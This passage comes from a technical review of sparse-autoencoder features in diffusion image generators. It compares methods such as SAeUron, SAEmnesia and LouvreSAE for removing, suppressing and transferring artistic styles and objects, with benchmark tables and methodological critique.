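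These percentages can't be compared directly with the lower 37 to 74 percent reported for U-Nets, because the two are calculated differently. The U-Net formula measures how much each vector differs from the average vector. Xu and colleagues pool the numbers from all the vectors and measure the variance of the whole collection, so constant differences between positions in the vector also count. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first averaging 100 and the second 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. An SAE that always output the average vector would explain 99.96 percent of the variance on the pooled measure and none on the U-Net measure. Large constant values in Nitro's early layers could therefore account for some of the near-perfect scores.

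The researchers ran the SAEs on 10,000 pictures to make the features searchable. They used SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, to turn the 64 patches that activated each feature most strongly into vectors, and indexed the feature by a weighted average of them. When a user types a phrase, the program returns the feature whose average is closest to it.

Searching with the vector for "red dress" could return a feature for dresses, so the researchers also tried subtracting the vector for "dress" before searching. This gave better edits on average with every dictionary they tested.

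Subtracting "a photograph of a street" from "a watercolour of a street" might find style features in the same way. But each patch covers only 1/64 of a SANA-Sprint picture and 1/256 of a Nitro picture. An area that small may show brushstrokes but rarely shows gloom. The 64-picture minimum could also exclude a feature for a rare style.

Their main benchmark has 1,000 edits, such as turning a green dress red or a wooden chair into a metal one. The program adds the retrieved feature's direction at every location inside the object's outline, at every denoising step. The researchers also generated a second picture from the changed prompt and used the average difference in activations as a reference edit. A single feature from the best dictionary achieved 86 percent of the reference edit's gain in SANA-Sprint and 78 percent in Nitro. They then reused the SANA-Sprint dictionaries, without retraining,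 in the slower multi-step model that SANA-Sprint derives from, and the best result was again 86 percent.

These results are good for one direction, but best-case. For each picture, the researchers tried ten strengths and kept the one with the highest score, and they used SigLIP 2 both to select the feature and to calculate the score. They don't report results for random directions, which could also show some gain when only the best of ten attempts is kept.

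More importantly for global style, the benchmark tests attributes of objects inside an outline. Colour and texture were among the easier categories, which is encouraging for the surface part of style. But turning a dress red doesn't change an image's style. A successful style edit should also change the background, and this benchmark counts background changes as damage.

### Suppressing ten styles

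Xu and colleagues did test whole styles in an experiment in the study's appendix. They trained a new classifier for each model, because an existing one identified fewer than 10 percent of the styles correctly, and chose ten styles that the new classifiers recognised reliably in both models. For each style, they generated pictures of eight subjects, such as cats, trees and buildings, using five random seeds per subject.

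They then looked for the one feature at layer 14 that best distinguished each style from the other nine, based on its average activation. While a picture was forming, they changed that feature's activation $z$ at each location to

$$z' = \begin{cases} -\bar{z}\,z & \text{if } z > \kappa \\ z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the feature's average activation over all locations in sample pictures of the style, and the threshold $\kappa$ is its average across all ten styles.

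The rule happens to change features with broad maps more. If a feature has an activation of 4 everywhere, its average is 4, and the edit changes 4 to −16. If it has an activation of 4 at a quarter of the locations and zero elsewhere, its average is 1, and the edit changes 4 to −4. This could explain some of the differences between styles.

The table shows how often the classifier no longer recognised the style. For each model, the researchers chose the dictionary that suppressed styles most while keeping average recognition of other styles, and of objects in plain pictures, at 90 percent or more. They chose it using the same pictures, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

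| Style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Blossom Season | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Comic Etch | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Mosaic | 100.0% | 32.5% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Pencil Drawing | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Pop Art | 5.0% | 92.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ukiyo-e | 75.0% | 2.5% |
| Van Gogh | 100.0% | 52.5% |
| Watercolor | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 44.0% |

A single feature was enough to suppress Van Gogh's style in every SANA-Sprint picture, but the same approach had little or no effect on Red Blue Ink in either model. The large differences between the models suggest that no style is inherently easy to remove with one feature. Much seems to depend on how a particular dictionary divides up the style. The researchers also show pictures that still have visible brushwork or mosaic patterns but count as successes, because the classifier only had to rate another style as more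 likely.

As a control, they applied the complete rule for a different style, for example the Mosaic rule to a Van Gogh picture. The average suppression was 3.5 percent in SANA-Sprint and 1.2 percent in Nitro. For every style, the suppression rate equalled the share of pictures that the classifier failed to recognise without any edit, so the mismatched rules made no measurable difference.

That control shows that the chosen features respond selectively, but not that their directions are especially good at removing a style. Each rule takes effect only where its feature exceeds the threshold, and a good Mosaic feature would rarely do so in a Van Gogh picture. To test the directions, one would add a different direction of the same size at the same locations. The object test has a similar gap because it uses plain pictures, where the style rules may seldom take effect. It doesn't show whether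 a Van Gogh cat is still recognisable as a cat after the edit.

Even so, this is the best measurement of image-wide style in a transformer so far.

### Two measurements that are still missing

None of these transformer studies repeats the stage-by-stage style test of Tinaz and colleagues. The closest is the watercolour test in Flux, which used a single prompt. Xu and colleagues suppressed styles in models that took only one or two steps, and they edited objects at every step in the slower SANA model.

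That slower model would be well suited to the missing test. A researcher could add one of its style features across the whole grid during one third of the steps at a time, and add random directions of equal size in each third as a control.

The studies also don't count image-wide features. Xu and colleagues kept only the strongest patch per picture, but they could run the same 10,000 pictures through the SAEs again and record what share of the locations each feature covers. Even a complete count could miss some styles in a model with separate text and image streams. At layer 18 of Flux, Mazur and colleagues found that many text features were active only on the end-of-prompt token, and they suggest that Flux uses such positions to collect information about the whole input. A style stored there would have no map over the image, so the count would not include it.

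None of the studies measured mood, but a method from Xu and colleagues could help. They had people label pictures as nude or not, picked the feature that best separated the two groups, and tested it on 118 new pictures. It ranked a nude picture above a non-nude one 98 percent of the time, with almost the same result whether they averaged its activation over the 4 strongest locations or all 1,024. The same procedure could search a transformer for a mood feature by using viewers' ratings of gloominess instead of nudity labels, without needing a name or an outline for the feature.

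## Can a style be removed or transferred by editing these features?

Researchers have removed styles from pictures by editing a single SAE feature at each denoising step. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, did this with 50 styles in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The target style disappeared from about 96 percent of the pictures, while objects and other styles nearly always remained. But both the generator and the SAE had been trained on those 50 styles, and SAEs trained on ordinary captions have done worse. SAE features can also transfer a painter's style to a photograph, although the main evidence comes from features of a separate image encoder.

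These tests are stricter than checking whether CLIP similarity rises. The target style has to go or appear, and everything else has to stay.

### Fifty styles and twenty objects

Cywiński and Deja used UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark for methods that make an image generator "unlearn" a concept. It combines 50 styles, such as Cartoon, Van Gogh, Byzantine and Bricks, with 20 objects, such as bears, sandwiches and waterfalls. It includes a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw all of them, and classifiers that recognise the styles and objects.

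Each test prompt names one object and one style, such as bears in the Cartoon style. If the aim is to remove Cartoon, researchers measure three rates:

- **Removal:** how often the classifier fails to recognise Cartoon when the prompt asks for it.
- **Same-domain retention:** how often it still recognises the other 49 styles.
- **Cross-domain retention:** how often it still recognises the objects.

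For removing an object, the last two rates cover the other 19 objects and the styles.

Style removal counts as successful whenever the classifier gives the edited image any label other than the original style. An edit to a cartoon bear therefore succeeds whether the result looks like a Van Gogh or has no particular style.

### Choosing a feature and reversing it

Cywiński and Deja trained one SAE for styles and another for objects. For each object, they used 80 short sentences, each once without a style and once with each of the 50 styles, for a total of 81,600 training prompts. They recorded the activations at all 50 denoising steps and treated each location at each step as a separate example. Each SAE therefore covered the whole denoising process, unlike those of Tinaz and colleagues. Each had 20,480 features, with an average of 32 active per location.

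The style SAE reads the output of block up.1.2, and the object SAE reads the output of up.1.1. Both blocks are in the upsampling half of the U-Net and work on a 16 by 16 grid. Cywiński and Deja chose them because they worked best in practice.

The method finds a style's feature using the same kind of score that Baker used for objects, but compares whole pictures. A feature that supplies 5 percent of all activation in cartoons and 0.2 percent elsewhere scores 0.05 − 0.002 = 0.048. Dividing by the total activation keeps features that are strong in every picture from dominating the ranking. The method calculates the score separately for each denoising step and, for styles, keeps only the top feature. That feature can change from step to step, so a style's edit may use several features.

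During image generation, the SAE encodes the block's output, and the program applies the same rule that Xu and colleagues used in their transformer experiment. Wherever the chosen feature's activation $z$ is above its average over all the sample pictures, the program multiplies it by $\gamma\,\mu_c$, where $\mu_c$ is the feature's average activation in pictures of the target style and $\gamma$ is a negative number. The program then decodes the result and adds back the part of the block's output that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

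$\gamma$ was −1 for every style. If $\mu_c$ is 2, an activation of 3 becomes −6, so the edit pushes the picture away from the style twice as strongly as the feature had pushed it towards the style.

Objects took more tuning. Cywiński and Deja chose the number of features, from 1 to 30, and the strength separately for each object.

### Removal and retention rates

The table compares SAeUron with four methods that don't use an SAE. ESD and SalUn fine-tune the generator, SPM adds small adapters to its layers, and SEOT removes the concept from the text representation of the prompt. Cywiński and Deja took the figures for these methods from the benchmark.

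| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SPM | 60.9% | 92.4% | 84.3% | 71.3% | 90.8% | 81.7% |
| SEOT | 56.9% | 94.7% | 84.3% | 23.3% | 95.6% | 82.7% |
| SAeUron | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

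ESD removes slightly more of the target style than SAeUron, but it spoils about a fifth of the pictures in other styles, while SAeUron spoils fewer than one in a hundred. That result also shows that the style classifier rarely mislabels these pictures, so classifier errors can't explain much of SAeUron's 95.8 percent removal rate.

Objects were harder to remove, partly because related objects share features. For example, in the first ten steps, feature 17704 was selected by score for both cats and dogs. It relates to the animals' heads, and removing dogs made the cats look worse.

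Cywiński and Deja also tested whether hostile prompts could bring back removed styles and objects. An automatic search added five tokens to the prompt and adjusted them over 40 rounds. The removal rate dropped only slightly for styles but sharply for objects. The drop for objects probably overstates the failure, because when an object is gone and nothing takes its place, the classifier's answer is close to random and the search can succeed by luck. The CLIP similarity between the pictures and the object's name barely changed, from 0.233 to 0.240.

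SAeUron did much worse on a broader target. On I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce many kinds of inappropriate pictures, it did only about as well as FMN, one of the weaker fine-tuning methods. Like "gloomy", "inappropriate" covers pictures with little visible in common, though it isn't a mood. The success with styles may therefore not carry over to mood.

### Removing several styles in sequence

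Removing a second concept by fine-tuning often damages the model further, because each round changes weights that the rest of the model also uses. SAeUron does not change the weights. To remove six styles, it applies six rules, each of which takes effect only where its own feature is strong.

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron and other methods by removing six styles one after another. The other methods kept less and less of the remaining content as more styles were removed, while SAeUron kept most of it. A later paper, *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025), reports that SAeUron's removal rate stayed between 97.0 and 97.2 percent from the first style, Abstractionism, to the sixth, Van Gogh.

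The same approach worked less well for objects. When Cassano and colleagues used SAeUron to remove nine objects, the removal rate was 64 percent, and the classifiers recognised only 48.4 percent of what should have remained.

### Were these features active across the whole image?

The style features are apparently not global by the definition used here. Cywiński and Deja overlaid the activation maps on the pictures and found that the features were strongly active on patches with the style's characteristic patterns and inactive elsewhere. In pictures in the Bricks style, for example, the feature followed the brick pattern. The features mostly covered the background and left out the object.

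The maps may exaggerate the contrast because Cywiński and Deja rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, which could make weak activation on the object look like no activation. But if the maps are roughly right, the best style removal so far doesn't depend on the kind of feature that Tinaz and colleagues described.

It is less clear how an edit to the background removes the style from the whole picture. Later layers may spread the change to the object, or the object may keep some of its style while the classifier judges mostly by the background. Cutting the object out of each edited picture and classifying it alone would distinguish these explanations.

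Cywiński and Deja also ran the edit in reverse to add a style. They gave the generator an empty prompt and added the chosen feature's direction at every location and every step. The resulting pictures had the look of the style. They applied the feature globally, although it is probably not a global feature. They showed examples of the result but did not score it.

A simple classifier could identify a picture's style from the activations of the chosen features alone about as well as from the whole dictionary. Its accuracy began to rise at about the 30th of 100 steps, later than for objects. Other researchers found the same order by switching prompts.

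### Why one feature was enough

The training data probably made the task easier. Each style appeared in 1 of every 51 training prompts, always under the same name and with the same 20 objects. The generator had also learned the styles from a similarly tidy set of pictures. With such data, a separate direction for each style is unsurprising, but an ordinary generator may represent a style such as watercolour differently.

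Cywiński and Deja tested part of this explanation by training an SAE on only 25 of the styles. The removal rate was 99.8 percent for those styles and 51.0 percent for the 25 left out of training. The rate at which other styles survived also fell, from 99.2 to 67.4 percent, while objects survived in about 98 percent of the pictures for both groups. The generator was the same for both, so the difference comes from the SAE. It had no separate feature for each left-out style, so the feature used to remove one was presumably shared by several styles.

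For its nudity test, SAeUron trained an SAE on 30,000 ordinary captions and only two prompts about naked people. According to Cassano and colleagues, SAeUron needed 205 features to reach its best result on this test.

Editing styles has also proved difficult with SAEs trained on less tidy data. *SharedSAE* didn't fully erase the styles it targeted, and Xu and colleagues got very uneven results using one feature per style. These studies used other generators and evaluation methods, so the comparison is rough.

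### Teaching the SAE which feature to use

SAEmnesia takes an SAE that has already trained without labels and trains it further with them. It uses the SAeUron score to assign one feature to each of the 20 objects and 50 styles. The labels come from the prompts. At each location, the additional training penalises an assigned feature that fails to respond to its own concept:

$$L_{CA} = -\log \sigma(v_c)$$

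Here $v_c$ is the feature's score before TopK, and $\sigma$ maps it to a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 at a score of 0 and 0.05 at a score of 3, so training raises the score whenever the concept is present. A second penalty applies when style features and object features rise and fall together.

This concentrated each object in fewer features. For "flowers", the highest score of any feature rose from 0.017 to 0.040, and that feature stood out from the rest. Removing an object then required editing only one feature, so Cassano and colleagues only had to try seven edit strengths. For SAeUron, they counted 210 combinations of strength and number of features.

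They focused on objects because they consider styles easier to remove, but they also tested all 50 styles. The next table adds their results to Cywiński and Deja's.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SAEmnesia | 96.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

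For styles, supervision made almost no difference to these rates, probably because SAeUron already needed only one feature at each denoising step. Supervision may still simplify the edit, since SAEmnesia uses the same feature for a style at every step. When Cassano and colleagues removed six styles in sequence, SAEmnesia's removal rate ended at 99.0 percent, compared with 97.2 percent for SAeUron. On styles left out of the supervised training, its rate was 53.1 percent, little better than SAeUron's 50.7 percent.

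For objects, they report an average gain of 9.2 percentage points over SAeUron. That comparison uses their own run of SAeUron's public code, which scored lower than Cywiński and Deja had published. Against the published scores, their method removes more of the target but keeps less of everything else, for a net gain of about 1.5 points.

A picture's labels apply to all its locations, so training pushes the Cartoon feature to be active on every part of a cartoon. If training succeeds, the feature's activation map will be even because of how the pictures were labelled. Such a map would show that information about the style is available at each location, but not that the generator or an unsupervised SAE represents the style as a separate feature.

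The method is also less proven outside the benchmark. In a preliminary test with objects in SDXL Turbo, it removed 63.6 percent of the targets but kept only 45.2 percent of the other objects. The classifiers were trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which accounts for some of the loss.

Some methods try to put a concept into one feature, but *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) lets each concept use many features and trains the SAE to keep the patterns of different concepts apart. Using many features may suit styles made up of light, colour and texture better than using one.

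### Style profiles from an image encoder

Transferring a style means adding one that the picture didn't have, usually from examples of an artist's work. *LouvreSAE* (Panda, Fein and colleagues, 2025) does this with Kandinsky 2.2, a two-stage image generator. The first stage produces a CLIP embedding, a vector of 1,280 numbers that summarises the whole picture. The second is a diffusion model that generates the picture from that embedding.

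This SAE takes the CLIP embedding as input, not the diffusion model's activations. Its features therefore show how CLIP represents style, but they aren't evidence that the denoiser has similar features. Each picture also has only one vector, so the features have no activation maps and can't be classified as global or local.

Panda and colleagues trained the SAE on about 5.2 million images, many of them artworks. They named some of its 20,480 features "thick brushwork", "flat design" and "chiaroscuro", a strong contrast of light and dark. To name a feature, they added it to a picture of a plain white sphere and showed a language model the result along with the images that activated the feature most. The sphere helps separate a texture from the subjects it usually appears with, which would be useful for naming features in a denoiser too.

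They define an artist's style as whatever stays the same in the embeddings while the subject changes. To build a style profile, they encode 40 of the artist's works and keep every feature that is active in at least 60 percent of them. Each of these features gets the value

$$V_j = S\,\bar{z}_j$$

where $\bar{z}_j$ is its average activation in the works where it is active, and $S$ is 5. The decoder turns the profile into a change of the embedding:

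$$E' = E + \alpha \sum_j V_j f_j$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 2 adds each feature at ten times its usual strength. A picture has about 32 active features on average, so a profile can hold at most about 54 features, and usually holds fewer.

Users can inspect the profiles. For example, Cézanne's and Renoir's profiles share several features, but the thick brushwork feature is stronger in Cézanne's. A user could turn that feature down and leave the others alone.

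Panda and colleagues compared their method with three others on artists from ArtBench10, a collection of artworks. B-LoRA trains small additions to the generator's weights, while InstantStyle and StyleShot feed a reference painting into the generator. Style loss uses an image-recognition network's activations to compare textures and colours, wherever they appear in the picture. Content loss compares activations at each location. Lower values are better for both losses and LPIPS.

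| Method | Generator | Style loss (× 10⁻⁵) | CLIP similarity to artist | Content loss | LPIPS | CLIP similarity to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-LoRA | SDXL | 16.3 | 0.21 | 42.5 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| InstantStyle | SDXL | 2.48 | 0.25 | 22.9 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| StyleShot | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.74 | 0.25 | 29.2 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| LouvreSAE | Kandinsky 2.2 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 35.0 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

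LouvreSAE has the best style scores, and its pictures best match the original's caption, but InstantStyle and StyleShot preserved more of the original picture as measured by content loss and LPIPS. Panda and colleagues argue that an artist's style includes layout and perspective, so some of these changes are desirable. That is reasonable for Hiroshige, but it makes the test less strict because damage to the content can then count as style.

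Some content leaks into the profiles. Impressionist brushwork appears mostly in pictures of gardens, parks and landscapes, so a profile can include gardens as well as brushwork. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 percent improved both style scores, to 1.55 and 0.28, perhaps partly by including more of the artist's usual subjects.

The choice of generator also complicates the comparison, since Kandinsky may score well on these measures whichever SAE is used. In a fairer test, Panda and colleagues kept Kandinsky and swapped in the SAE from *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, an earlier project that trained on 1.4 million image embeddings. Style loss rose to 2.18 and similarity to the artist fell to 0.21, while similarity to the caption rose to 0.30. The SAE trained on art therefore transfers more style.

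LouvreSAE is also fast. Building a profile and making one picture took 35 seconds, compared with 60 for StyleShot, 78 for InstantStyle and 690 for B-LoRA.

### Is the SAE needed?

A researcher can often edit a style without a dictionary. The simplest method is difference-of-activations steering. Run the generator on many prompts with "watercolour" and on the same prompts without it, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

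$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

Adding $v$ should make a picture more like a watercolour, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Writing each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error $e$ gives

$$v = \sum_i \big(\bar{z}_{i,\text{with}} - \bar{z}_{i,\text{without}}\big) f_i + \big(\bar{e}_{\text{with}} - \bar{e}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

The difference vector $v$ contains every feature that changes with the style, in the right proportions, as well as anything the SAE missed. Editing one feature keeps only one term of this sum. Suppose watercolour raises one feature by 3 and nine others by 1 each, all in perpendicular directions. The first feature's direction then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $v$.

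Leaving unwanted features out of an edit can also help. If the watercolour pictures happen to contain more flowers, $v$ will add flowers, but someone using the SAE's dictionary can see the flower feature and drop it. The SAE also gives each location its own activation, so an edit like SAeUron's can act only where the style is present. Steering with $v$ can do something similar if one first measures how much of $v$ each location contains.

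Direct comparisons in image generators don't establish whether SAE features work better than other editing methods. SAE features did better in Surkov and colleagues' benchmark, about equally well in Yeung and colleagues' experiment, and somewhat worse than a difference vector in Xu and colleagues' test on objects. The difference vector had an advantage because it came from a picture that already showed the desired result.

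Concept sliders, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, are another alternative. A slider is a small addition to the generator's weights:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, so they have few parameters to train. Training uses opposing descriptions, such as "old person" and "young person", and adjusts the matrices so that adding their product moves pictures towards one description and away from the other. The user can then vary $\alpha$ to control the strength of the change. Gandikota and colleagues made sliders for age, weather, expressions and styles.

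A slider can adjust many layers together, which suits a style spread over colour, texture and shape. But it needs separate training for each concept, and nobody can interpret what it contains. The comparisons by Cywiński and Deja, Cassano and colleagues, and Panda and colleagues don't include sliders. The most similar method they include is SPM, which also trains a small adapter for each concept and removed 60.9 percent of styles. Its adapters have a different purpose, though, so this result is weak evidence of how a slider would perform.

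### The dispute over SAEs and simpler steering

The sharpest criticism of steering with SAEs comes from research on language models. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features were not competitive. Difference vectors were also better than SAE features at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

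If the same holds for image generators, SAEs would be a roundabout way to add a style, since a user can write "watercolour" in the prompt. Removing a style is less simple because the prompt may imply it without naming it. SEOT, which works on the prompt's text representation, removed only 56.9 percent of styles on UnlearnCanvas.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the problem lies largely in how features are chosen. Researchers usually choose a feature by what activates it, assuming that a feature people can interpret will also be good for steering (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*). Arad and colleagues scored features separately for what activates them and for how they affect the output, and found that few score well on both. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering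 improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that train on labelled examples.

Vision models show some sign of the same problem. Panda and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 10 to 15 percent of features were highly steerable. So an SAE can contain a good direction for a style even if the feature that best recognises the style has no effect when added.

SAeUron, *SharedSAE*, and the style experiment by Xu and colleagues all rank features by activation, so their failures may be due to the choice of feature as much as to the dictionary. For example, when Xu and colleagues' top feature for a style had little effect, a lower-ranked feature might have worked better.

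Checking this would take little compute. A researcher could edit the same 40 pictures with each of the 20 highest-scoring features for a style, 800 edited pictures in all, and rank the features by how much the style classifier's output changes. The difference vector should also get 800 trials, at different strengths and in different blocks, and both methods should then be tested on new prompts.
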